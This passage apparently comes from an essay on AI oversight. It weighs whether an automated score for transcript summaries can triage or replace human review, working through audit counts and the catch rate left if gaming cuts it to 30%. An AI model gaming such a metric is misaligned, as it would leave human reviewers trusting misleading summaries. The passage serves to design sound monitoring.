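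The case for triage is fairly easy to test. A team could audit 200 flagged summaries and 200 that passed. With the rates in the example, it would expect about 28 misleading summaries in the first group and one in the second. Even if gaming had cut the catch rate to 30%, it would expect about 12 and three. Triage can also work with a mediocre metric, since a wrong flag only wastes reading time. But people may spend all their time on flagged summaries, so the team should reserve some time for random transcripts.

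Replacing human review demands much more of a score than triage does, because no later check will catch errors in the summaries it passes. The fair comparison is with the human check it would replace, including that check's mistakes. If reviewers would only have skimmed the transcript, a well-tested score might do no worse. If nobody would have opened the transcript, the score replaces no check, and using it for triage can only help.

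The audits also limit how much human reading a score can replace. Showing that at most 0.3% of passed summaries are misleading takes 1,000 audits that find no misleading summaries. Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week in August 2026. At that rate, the audits would take 20 weeks, and they would have to start over with every new summarizer.
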